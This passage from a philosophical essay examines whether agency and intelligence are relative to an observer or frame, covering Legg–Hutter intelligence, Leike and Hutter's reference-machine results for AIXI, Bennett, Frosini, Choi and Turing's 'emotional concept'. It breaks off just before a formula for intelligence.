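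This sounds like the case for frame-dependence, but Weinbaum and Veitas think boundaries form in the world, whereas Abel and colleagues treat a boundary as a commitment that somebody makes. Weinbaum and Veitas call the process individuation, a term they take from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Two people who argue until they agree on something become a system with some identity of its own, and evolution produced distinct organisms without anyone defining their boundaries. Such a system's individuality "does not depend on an external observer", only on the relations that have stabilised among its parts. So even if no boundary is given in advance, it doesn't follow that an observer has to draw it. This view implies a very broad notion of intelligence, because rivers, stars and wars also individuate, and Weinbaum and Veitas accept that all of these have a limited intelligence.

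More recently, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) objected in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and that agency could therefore no longer be an objective feature of anything. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a similar concern about approaches that model agents from the outside, because their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

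Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react to their input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but process their input by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues say that only a Class III system can be an agent, although being in Class III is not enough. To illustrate this, they simulated three devices: a simple thermostatic switch, a memristor, and a memristor with an extra mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. They gave each device a signal that sped up from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second. The switch responded equally strongly throughout, and the ordinary memristor's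 response soon settled. Only the adaptive memristor responded more and more strongly as the signal sped up.

The difference between the devices is real, but Kagan and colleagues had to make choices to describe it. They estimated sensitivity over windows of about four seconds, because shorter windows would give noisy results and longer ones might average the adaptation away. They also had to decide what belongs to a device's state and what belongs to its rule. The ordinary memristor's response also depends on its history, but they attribute this to an internal state that changes under a fixed rule. Yet the adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changes according to fixed equations. If someone counted that sensitivity as part of the state, the device would have a fixed rule and drop to Class II. Zadeh's remark was about this choice. Kagan and colleagues even put thermostats in two classes, with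 on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

Their own test is therefore relative to a frame. If frame-dependence made a feature a matter of perspective, Class III would be one too.

### The speed of a train

A train passes through a station at 100 km/h relative to the platform. Relative to an empty wagon rolling in the same direction at 60 km/h on the next track, the train is moving at 40 km/h. Relative to a suitcase on the train's luggage rack, it isn't moving at all. Speed is defined only relative to a frame of reference, so none of these is the train's real speed.

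Nobody has to be watching, however. Physicists sometimes call a frame an observer, but an empty wagon can serve as a frame, and two asteroids had a speed relative to each other long before anyone could measure it. Once the frame is part of the statement, it is true for everyone, so people on the platform can agree that the train is moving at 40 km/h relative to the wagon.

There is also an exact rule for moving from one frame to another. If the train has speed v in the station's frame and the wagon has speed u in the same direction, the train's speed relative to the wagon is:

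v′ = (v − u) / (1 − uv/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. At train speeds the denominator is so close to 1 that subtraction is enough, and 100 − 60 gives 40. Some facts, such as whether the train hits a cow on the track, need no conversion because they are the same in every frame.

Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but it isn't observer-relative in the way that money is. Dependence on a chosen description therefore doesn't by itself imply dependence on an observer, so the objection from Kagan and colleagues fails as it stands. Any attempt to use Abel and colleagues' conclusion to prove that there are no facts about agency apart from observers fails for the same reason.

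But frames for agency may be unlike frames for speed. There may be no rules for converting between them, in which case people who use different frames could not compare their judgments. Frames for agency may also contain something that only an observer can supply, such as a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A wagon can serve as a frame for speed, but it is hard to see how it could supply such a principle.

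### Moving between frames for agency

Abel and colleagues give no conversion rules, but other researchers have found some partial ones. Jiang works out what changes and what stays the same when the boundary moves. In a simple example, a program sees screen A half the time and screen B the other half. Its only button earns 1 point on A and nothing on B. The program can't distinguish the screens, so it always predicts 0.5 points.

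If an engineer treats this inability as part of the program, there are two screens, and the program's expectation is wrong for both. If the engineer treats it as part of the environment, there is only one kind of screen, which gives a point half the time, and the program's expectation is exactly right. A standard performance bound guarantees an average of at least 0.5 points when the environment has one screen, but only −0.5 when it has two, which is uninformative because no score can fall below zero. The program has only one button to press, so it averages 0.5 points under either description.

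So the accuracy of the program's predictions depends on the boundary, but its actions and rewards do not. Jiang then restates the guarantee in terms that don't depend on the boundary. This resembles the cow on the line, although it covers only one family of learning programs, not agency in general.

When two descriptions of a system use different variables, there is a rule for whether the coarser one agrees with the more detailed one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies this rule to a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed description treats these as two agents, neither of which is trying to maximise the reward, while a coarser description treats them as one agent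 that is trying to maximise it.

Kenton and colleagues had presented both descriptions as accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse one is a faithful summary of the detailed one. Their requirement is that two calculations give the same probabilities:

- Make a change in the detailed model, work out what happens, and translate the result into coarse terms.
- Translate the change itself into coarse terms, and work out what happens in the coarse model.

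This must hold for every change that the translation covers. If it does, a person who sees two agents and a person who sees one can both be right, much as two people can both be right about a train's speed when one measures it relative to the station and the other relative to the wagon.

The rule is weaker than the one for speeds. Anyone can convert speeds in both directions without losing information, but a coarse description may leave out details that nobody can recover from it. Some pairs of descriptions have no translation between them. Jørgensen and colleagues also say that which translations are acceptable depends on the context, so some choice remains.

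They do prove, however, that under two assumptions an observer cannot make an agent out of unresponsive parts, such as a heap of stones, just by describing them as one thing. If no part of a group changes how it acts in response to changes in how anything else works, the group as a whole is not an agent either, except in the trivial sense in which anything is an agent with a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally. The first assumption is that the coarse description preserves every difference in the information on which the group acts. The second is that every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

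### Some frames predict better than others

We have to choose a frame, but some frames can be better than others. Speed is objective even though there is no physical reason to prefer one steadily moving frame over another. Frames for agency differ more in quality, because some help people predict what a system will do and others don't.

For example, a technician who says that a broken thermostat's output is stuck at 20 degrees can already predict everything it will do, and can't predict anything more by adding that its goal is 20 degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a goal is just as uninformative if every outcome satisfies it equally.

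Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to treat a whole country as an agent. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by assuming that each country was a single agent with its own preferences. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that ignored the alterations. They repeated this for three voting systems: adopting the median vote, letting one randomly chosen citizen decide, and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, in which citizens pay for the costs that their votes impose on others.

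| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The researchers treated the country as the agent each time, and this frame worked for two of the voting systems but not for the third, so choosing the frame was not enough to make it work. The simulation is only a proof of concept, however, and the failure has more than one possible explanation. A neural network had to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's, which Jørgensen and colleagues say is difficult when a random citizen decides. The frame might work better with a better translation.

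The table also helps with the worry that only an observer can say which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues treat agency as a yes-or-no question, though they allow that it could come in degrees. A yes-or-no answer requires a threshold, just as "too heavy" requires the airline's limit. Someone has to decide whether an 88.6% reduction in error is enough to call a country an agent, but once they have chosen how to measure the reduction, they don't get to choose its size.

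Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, without endorsing it. The choice would still depend partly on the observer, because observers differ in what they can calculate. Samengo observes that people ascribe purposes to things when they see no other source of order or when that source would be too hard to represent. Dennett's super-physicists may easily represent sources that people can't. Samengo concludes that "the interesting part of agency is the observer", but also warns that people who see a hidden intention behind everything predict badly. The best frame may therefore depend on an observer's resources and on what the observer wants to predict. Even when these are fixed, the observer can still be wrong about which frame is best.

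Other researchers judge interpretations by whether they are consistent with a system's physical workings, not by comparing predictions. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) does this for systems that could be interpreted as drawing inferences, and *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the method to goals. Whether a particular interpretation fits a system then has a definite answer, but several may fit, and the system's workings alone don't determine which is correct. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) goes further and treats a description in terms of goals as an optional perspective, not an inherent property of the system. But even if a description is optional, it may be true when nobody uses it, since people can also describe the train without mentioning its speed.

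The harder case is when two frames fit a system and predict its behaviour equally well but give opposite answers about whether it is an agent, and no rule converts one answer into the other. The observer would then have to choose between them, and there might be no further fact about which was right. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, but many interpretations can agree that it is one. Nobody has yet shown how often interpretations conflict in a way that better prediction or translation couldn't resolve.

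## Can a mathematical measure of intelligence do without an observer?

If frames give conflicting verdicts and nothing decides between them, an evaluator might try to avoid choosing by using all of them. Legg and Hutter do something similar with tests. Any single test favours the abilities its author had in mind, so they score an agent in every environment a computer could simulate and combine the results into one number.

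### The Legg–Hutter measure

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts. For every history of what the agent has seen and done, the policy gives the probability of each possible next action.
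- μ is an environment. For every such history, it gives the probability of what the agent receives next, which is an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes the environment. The program has to run on one particular universal computer, the reference machine. A universal computer is one that can carry out any computation if someone gives it the right program.
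- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

Legg and Hutter leave out environments that no computer could simulate, because many of these have no finite description and nobody could run a test in them. Infinitely many environments remain, and they can't all have the same positive weight because the total would be infinite.

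Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which no examiner would accept. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, which rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

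Legg and Hutter illustrate the point with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. After a few rounds, any sensible player will say yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. They still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew. So doing well in one environment isn't enough to make a player intelligent, and which answer is "most likely to succeed" depends on how much weight each possible environment gets.

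Legg and Hutter hoped that averaging over all environments would remove the tester's bias. In an interactive test of a person, a tester sets problems, gives feedback and watches how the person adapts, so the tester's prejudices can easily affect the result. A formal test would automate the tester's role. Legg and Hutter called their measure objective because, unlike the Turing test, it needs no panel of judges. They called it unbiased because it favours simpler environments, "no matter what they are", rather than any particular kind of ability.

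Legg and Hutter also removed the need to choose how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 points per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 point per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 points to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually settle such cases by choosing how much to discount later rewards. Legg and Hutter didn't want "a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter", so they capped the total reward in each environment and let the environment determine how to spread it over time. However, the reference machine remained a free parameter.

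### Where the rewards come from

In the formula, the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. One environment may reward checkmate, while another with the same board and pieces may reward a player for losing them all. The sum includes both environments, so no evaluator has to decide which goal is right.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this arrangement is a simplification. A universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, and reward is strictly speaking "an interpretation of the state of the environment". Humans have such an interpretation built in, for example in the pain of touching something hot. But reward can't be left entirely to the agent, because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum. The most accurate model, they say, would have a separate goal system that rewards the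 agent based on the state of the environment. They include this system in the environment for convenience.

The formula doesn't need an observer to supply an interpretation or a goal, because it covers every computable way of assigning rewards, whether or not anyone has ever adopted it. The evaluator influences the measure through the weights instead.

### Two agents and two machines

Suppose there were only two environments, chess and losing chess. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in chess and 0.2 in losing chess, and agent 2 earns the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest program for chess is 1 bit long and the shortest for losing chess is 3 bits long. Programs for these games could be this short on a real machine only if someone had built the games into it, but the arithmetic is the same for longer programs.

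The weights are 2⁻¹ = 0.5 for chess and 2⁻³ = 0.125 for losing chess. Agent 1 therefore scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475, and agent 2 scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.2125. A second machine has the 1-bit program for losing chess and the 3-bit program for chess:

| Reference machine | Weight of chess | Weight of losing chess | Score of agent 1 | Score of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program for chess | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
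| Short program for losing chess | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2125 | 0.475 |

Agent 1 is more than twice as intelligent as agent 2 on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, though the agents and their opponents play exactly the same way in both cases.

Legg and Hutter listed this as a weakness in 2006 and suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, though it could matter for agents less complex than the machine.

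### Why the constant does not help

The invariance theorem seems to limit how much the choice of universal machine matters. A program for one universal machine can run on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every program. So the lengths of the shortest programs for an environment on the two machines differ by at most a constant number of bits, and this constant is the same for every environment.

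In the example, a constant of only 2 bits was enough to reverse the order. The program's length is an exponent in the formula, so adding c bits to the program divides its weight by 2^c. Two bits change a weight by a factor of 4. A 100-bit translator, about as long as a dozen typed characters, could change it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

The theorem does give a very weak rule for converting scores. An agent's score on one machine must be at least 1/2^c of its score on the other. Agent 1 scores 0.475 on the first machine, so it must score at least 0.119 on the second. The corresponding upper limit, 1.9, is uninformative because no score can exceed 1.

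Hutter later returned to the problem with Jan Leike. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares it with prediction, where the choice of machine matters much less. Ray Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of digits by giving more weight to simpler explanations. If a computer program generates the sequence, the method makes a limited number of mistakes, and a different reference machine changes the limit only by a constant. The predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it can recover from bad initial assumptions.

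An agent that acts may never recover from a mistaken belief, because it sees only the results of what it does. Someone who never opens a door because they believe it leads to death won't find out that it is safe. Experience does even less to correct an intelligence score, because the weights in the formula stay the same whatever happens.

### How far a score can move

Leike and Hutter's results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI weights all computable environments by their simplicity, updates these weights as it gains experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. If AIXI uses the same reference machine as the measure, it has the highest possible score, because it maximises the quantity the formula measures.

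Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can act foolishly if its universal Turing machine is badly chosen. They take any computable policy, however silly, and choose a machine on which a very short program describes an environment that punishes departures from that policy. The environment behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the policy, but after one departure it gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

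For example, the weights can be chosen so that AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to the punishing environment. AIXI then expects a reward of less than 0.01 from disobeying, even if disobedience would bring a perfect reward in every other environment. So it obeys whenever it expects obedience to bring more than 0.01. It also never learns that the threat is empty, because the punishing environment and the normal one look identical to an obedient agent. If the policy it obeys is to predict only every third digit correctly, AIXI will get a third of the digits right, and an agent that guesses ones and zeros at random will beat it.

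From this Leike and Hutter derive several results about intelligence scores:

- Any computable policy can score as close as one likes to the maximum, given a suitable reference machine. One such policy is to do nothing.
- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum when the measure uses another machine.
- Someone who wants a particular AIXI to fail can leave it alone and rig the measure, so that AIXI scores at most 0.01, say, while the best agents score at least 0.99.

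An evaluator can easily rig the measure against AIXI by finding out what it does first and giving 99% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0. Scores never reach exactly 0 or 1, because the sum always includes one environment where every agent gets full reward and another where every agent gets none.

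If only a fixed number of steps matters, there is even a machine on which all policies tie for the highest score. It reads the beginning of each program as a list of the agent's actions to reverse. Every list has the same weight, so "left" and "right" bring the same reward on average.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", but their results show that it is relative to a machine. Once someone has chosen the machine, each agent has one score, regardless of anyone's opinion. Changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, just as changing the reference frame can reverse which of two trains is faster. A train moving at 100 km/h relative to the station is faster than one moving at 40 km/h, but relative to a wagon moving at 80 km/h in the same direction, their speeds are 20 km/h and 40 km/h. The results do refute the hope that the formula alone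 can settle which of two agents is more intelligent.

### Attempts to avoid the choice

One way to avoid choosing weights is to judge agents by Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't depend on a reference machine, and AIXI satisfies it, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. Wherever a rival acts differently from a given policy, some environment rewards that policy's action and punishes the rival's. By this criterion, therefore, an agent that does nothing is as good as any other.

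Another approach is to look for a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with shorter translators making a move more likely. He hoped that the time spent on each machine would settle into a stable pattern, but no such pattern exists.

An evaluator could instead require a machine to have short translators to and from some ordinary machine. The evaluator would still have to choose the ordinary machine, and the requirement may not exclude the bad machines. With the threshold of 0.01, the machine that makes AIXI obey a policy can run any program of the ordinary machine with about seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction is longer, but much of the extra length describes the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

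Researchers have had more success repairing the agent. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, an agent that deliberately explores and whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible, whichever machine it uses. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally, and also recommends more exploration. But exploration doesn't help an evaluator who wants to compare two agents. BayesExp's guarantee is also a poor criterion of intelligence, because it compares an agent only with the best it can still do from its current position. An agent that enters an inescapable trap, where every action earns almost nothing, meets the criterion perfectly from then on.

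*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists two problems with the Legg–Hutter measure. It depends on a reference machine, and it favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments have shortest programs of more than 100 bits. Legg and Hutter intended this bias, but it is still a judgment about which successes matter most.

None of this shows that sensible reference machines often disagree. Leike and Hutter designed theirs to produce bad results, and they say people should regard them as unnatural. Most programming languages, for example, have no built-in command for "hell", an environment where the agent never gets any reward. Perhaps all the machines that anyone would seriously propose would rank a person above a mouse and a mouse above a thermostat. But Legg and Hutter only expected this agreement and didn't prove it. It also can't hold for all machines,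 because AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own reference machine but can score very low under another.

### Bennett and computational dualism

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees AIXI's trouble as a symptom of a wider mistake. Descartes thought that the mind was a separate substance that acted on the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks that AI researchers treat software in much the same way, as a mind that acts on the world through a computer. He calls this computational dualism and describes it with three functions, one inside the other:

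f₃(f₂(f₁))

Here f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which the software pursues its goals. The chess program in the locked office can't move a knight without a processor, and it would play different moves, or none, on a processor that interpreted its instructions differently. Its success depends on f₂(f₁), so Bennett regards any claim about the performance of f₁ alone as subjective.

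This is a fair point about software, but it explains only some of Leike and Hutter's results. If they build AIXI on a different machine, it behaves differently, as software may on a different processor. If they instead choose the measure's reference machine to disadvantage AIXI, it behaves as before but gets a terrible score. Legg and Hutter define an agent by its behaviour, whether a program or a person pressing buttons produces it, so the agent already includes the effects of any interpreter. The measure's reference machine separately determines how simple each environment is.

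Bennett's own proposal removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. He starts with the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it holds. Someone then selects a vocabulary, which is a limited set of facts, such as everything that could be true of a particular computer. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. A policy is a statement in the vocabulary that restricts which outputs the system may give.

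Several policies often fit the same experience. Legg and Hutter would prefer the shortest, but a policy's length depends on the language it is written in. Bennett prefers the weakest, meaning the one that rules out least. He measures weakness by counting the statements in the vocabulary that contain the policy, alone or with further details. If every task is equally likely, the weakest correct policy has the best chance of remaining correct when the task grows. Bennett equates intelligence with this ability to generalise from few examples. He considers his measure objective because weakness concerns what a policy allows, not how anyone expresses it.

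But weakness also depends on a choice. Suppose a mouse smells cheese on Monday and finds some behind a yellow door. On Tuesday there is no smell, and choosing the yellow door is a mistake. The rules "yellow door on Mondays" and "yellow door when there is a smell" both fit this experience.

Suppose the vocabulary has terms for Monday, the smell, the yellow door and rain, and that rain washes away smells. (It also needs a term for the odourless Tuesday, which is incompatible with both rules.) Three statements contain the Monday rule: the rule by itself, with a smell, and with rain. Only two contain the smell rule: the rule by itself and on a Monday. The Monday rule is therefore weaker, so Bennett's method selects it. If "weekend" replaces "rain", the mouse's experience stays the same, but the method selects the smell rule. That rule is now in three statements and the Monday rule in two, because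 there can be a smell at the weekend but it can't be both Monday and the weekend.

Bennett accepts that the vocabulary matters, and he compares vocabularies as well as policies. In his account, a system can reach the upper limit of intelligence for certain if its vocabulary leaves out no facts. That would remove the choice between "rain" and "weekend", but he adds that nobody can build such a system, because real ones have finite vocabularies.

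Two other choices remain even if the vocabulary is unrestricted. According to Bennett, which outputs count as correct "is arbitrary", so someone still has to specify the task. He also treats all tasks as equally likely, arguing that any other distribution would mean that the environment preferred some goals to others. But equal weighting is still a choice, and a different vocabulary gives a different list of tasks to weight.

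So Bennett mostly moves the choice from the reference machine to the vocabulary and the task. This helps somewhat, because a vocabulary can describe what a particular body can register, while an abstract reference machine needn't have anything to do with the agent. For example, a mouse can smell things that people can't, regardless of who is testing it.

### An observer inside the definition

*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* instead includes the observer in the definition of intelligence. The mathematician P. Frosini works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In his model, an observer consists of two functions. One takes the state of the whole grid and returns the perceived state of the thing under study, or 0 if the observer doesn't find it there. The other returns the perceived state of the thing's surroundings. An entity is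 an unbroken series of perceived states other than 0, and its intelligence is the number of steps it survives.

In one example, a small pattern called a glider moves across the grid until it hits a block and disappears. The observer perceives it at 15 successive moments, from 0 to 14, so its intelligence is 14.

One objection is that a sequoia outlives a man but isn't more intelligent. Frosini replies that the comparison needs a suitable model, just as nobody would assess a chess player's skill by examining her metabolism. In a model where the man and the tree compete for survival, the man can cut the tree down. So survival means lasting within whatever model the evaluator has chosen.

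Although Frosini says that intelligence depends strictly on the observer, his observer need not be human or even intelligent. He describes contests between virtual robots in which a referee program decides which robots are still alive, usually with no person watching. Once someone has specified the two functions, anyone can work out that the glider's intelligence is 14. Frosini's observer therefore plays much the same role as Legg and Hutter's reference machine. Each is a mathematical object that someone has to choose, but once chosen it gives everyone the same answer. Frosini calls some observers unusual and the human one the most natural, but he has no formal definition of a natural observer. Leike and Hutter have the same difficulty in defining a natural machine.

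A reference machine only weights environments, but Frosini's observer also determines whether there is an entity at all. If the observer fails to detect the glider at moment 7, the definition yields two entities, each with an intelligence of 6. Most people would say the observer had missed the glider. Frosini doesn't allow this, since he thinks anyone who corrects the observer has merely substituted another one. As a result, his observers can never be wrong, which makes it hard to explain why people improve their tests.

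Including the observer lets Frosini prove that any sufficiently intelligent entity will at some point react differently to what looks like the same situation to an observer with limited powers of discrimination, whether or not the observer notices. Frosini calls such an entity contradictory. Suppose a referee can distinguish 3 states of a robot, counting its absence, and 4 states of the arena, which makes 12 combinations. If the robot survives for more than 12 steps, some combination must occur twice. If the robot and the arena always reacted to a combination in the same way, everything would repeat from then on and the robot would never die. So if the arena is predictable and the robot eventually dies, the robot must have reacted differently to the same combination at some point.

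### A measure that claims to need no observer

Kang-Sin Choi takes the other side in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, published in April 2026. He claims that his measure requires no observer, no reward from outside and no specified environment. He calls it intelligence density:

intelligence density = log N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of a full description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other.

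Choi compares two ways of multiplying by their density, which is log₂ N divided by C, where N is the number of problems a method can solve and C is the length of its description in bits. A table of all products of single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 6.6/700, or 0.01. The method that children learn at school takes about 800 bits to describe, including that table, and works for numbers of any length. For two n-digit numbers, log₂ N is about 6.6n, so the density is only 0.008 for single digits but 0.83 for 100-digit numbers, and it keeps growing with n. Choi says that a system knows a domain if N grows without limit while C stays the same. No table passes this test, not even the philosopher Ned Block's imagined table of every possible conversation.

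Searle objects that computation is observer-relative. Choi replies that independence is a fact about the lengths of shortest programs, not about observers. Choi points out that these lengths again depend on a reference machine, but here the invariance theorem helps, because his main question is whether a quantity grows without limit, and adding a constant does not change the answer. In this respect he improves on the Legg–Hutter measure, where the constant appears in an exponent.

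Other choices affect even the yes-or-no verdict. Choi says that a circuit for adding n-bit numbers computes sums but doesn't know addition, because numbers twice as long require about twice as many gates. Yet a larger circuit can repeat one small unit, so it could be described by giving the unit once and the number of copies. If C measured this description, it would hardly grow with n, while N and therefore the circuit's density would still grow without limit. Choi could insist on counting every gate, but he doesn't count the paper a person uses for long multiplication, although longer numbers need more of it. He leaves the paper out because he places working memory outside the system.

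Choi acknowledges that N and C depend on the domain and on the level of description. He treats a brain described by its synapses and sentences as a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. He compares this to physics, where some researchers study quarks and others protons, and nobody thinks physics is defective as a result. He adds that storing a neural network's weights in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles C but can't change the verdict. That is true of any change by a constant factor, but the two descriptions of the adding circuit differ by much more than a constant factor.

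Choi also grants that judgments about degrees of independence depend on who makes them, a role he calls the interrogator. An ordinary compression program treats "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as almost the same output, while a poet may find them as different as a river and a mountain are to a geographer. Choi attributes such disagreements to the limits of real interrogators. An ideal interrogator with unlimited computing power would always find the shortest possible description, and independence would again be a matter of yes or no.

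This answer works only in part. Real interrogators can be wrong about the length of a shortest program, so their disagreements don't show that there is no fact to disagree about. But even the ideal interrogator would find that outputs can be more or less closely related. If two outputs of 1,000 bits have 500 bits in common and are otherwise unrelated, knowing one shortens the description of the other by about half. Choi's definition requires that it shorten the description by approximately nothing, and someone has to decide what counts as approximately nothing. For short outputs, the choice of reference machine also matters. "A lovely dog" is only 96 bits at 8 bits per character, and the constant difference in shortest program length between two machines can easily be larger than that.

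The greatest difficulty for Choi's claim is that the density doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct. He says this is what makes the measure observer-independent, and he would call a system that generalises but gives wrong answers "poorly calibrated", not unintelligent. He also admits that a source of pure random noise technically passes his test. To exclude it, he appeals to correctness, which he says is always relative to a domain and, in matters such as taste, to a population of evaluators.

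Suppose someone alters the multiplication program so that it adds 1 to every product. Every answer is now wrong, but the program has as many independent outputs as before and a description only a few bits longer, so its density is practically unchanged. If intelligence is a general capacity to produce varied results by a compact method, the two programs are equally intelligent, and no evaluator has to say what they are for. If intelligence is success at goals, as McCarthy and Legg and Hutter hold, only the original program succeeds at multiplication. Somebody or something then has to settle that the program is supposed to multiply, even though an evaluator doesn't decide what the correct products are.

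## Is intelligence partly a reaction in the person who judges?

In the proposals so far, an observer chooses something, such as a goal, a frame or a reference machine, and everyone who makes the same choice gets the same answer. The observer's reaction to the system makes no difference. The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested a more personal role for the observer. He titled the last section of "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". If he meant the title literally, a system's intelligence depends partly on how people respond to it.

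### A paper machine and a poor chess player

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, points to a passage that most writers on Turing overlook. Turing says that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If they can explain and predict its behavior, or if it seems to have little plan, they are not much tempted to see intelligence in it. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second has found out the rules it follows.

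Turing then describes a small chess experiment with three people. Computers were scarce in 1948, so he used a "paper machine", a person with pencil and paper who follows written rules exactly as a computer follows a program. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates the paper machine and should be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that he can work fairly fast. C sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another, who is either A or the paper machine. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and that he had done an experiment of roughly this kind.

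C's difficulty comes partly from what he doesn't know. B works out each of the machine's moves from the rules, so he is in the position of Turing's second man. B and C see the same moves, but only C is likely to sense a mind behind them.

Turing's remark is about what people regard as intelligent, and on its own it proves little about intelligence. A doctor's training affects which moles she regards as cancerous, but that doesn't make cancer an emotional concept. Anyone who claims that intelligence itself is partly a reaction in the person who judges has to show that Turing meant more than this, or argue for the claim independently.

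Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, argues that Turing meant more than that every judgment involves a judge. That would be true of all concepts, she says, and he writes as if intelligence were exceptional. Peter Millican reads Turing as warning people to guard against prejudice. Proudfoot replies that Turing's imitation game, which grew out of the chess experiment, tests whether a judge imagines intelligence in the machine. She concludes that for Turing the judge's response is part of the concept of intelligence, not merely a sign that intelligence is present.

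Millican's reading is plausible, since "temptation" is an odd word for a reaction that partly makes a thing intelligent. But Turing also wrote that the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical", a remark about the concept and not just about people who misapply it. The text is consistent with both readings. Whether Turing held the view doesn't settle whether it is right.

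### Intelligence and colour

Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if the reactions of suitable observers help settle what it applies to. Their usual example is colour. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, explains that on this view nobody can analyse colour solely in terms of electromagnetic radiation, because an object is red only if it looks red. A simple version of the theory says:

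x is red if and only if x looks red to normal observers in normal conditions.

By this standard a ripe tomato is red. It may look grey at dusk, and a person with red-green colour blindness may confuse it with an unripe one, but the standard assumes normal light and normal colour vision. The tomato is also red in a closed fridge, because it would look red if someone with normal colour vision took it out into daylight. So people can be wrong about whether a response-dependent concept applies, and it can apply to things nobody is looking at.

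This makes colour different from money as well as from mass. If people became convinced, without looking at any, that ripe tomatoes are green, the tomatoes would still be red, because their colour depends on how they would look, whereas the value of a banknote depends on what people accept.

The corresponding formula for intelligence is:

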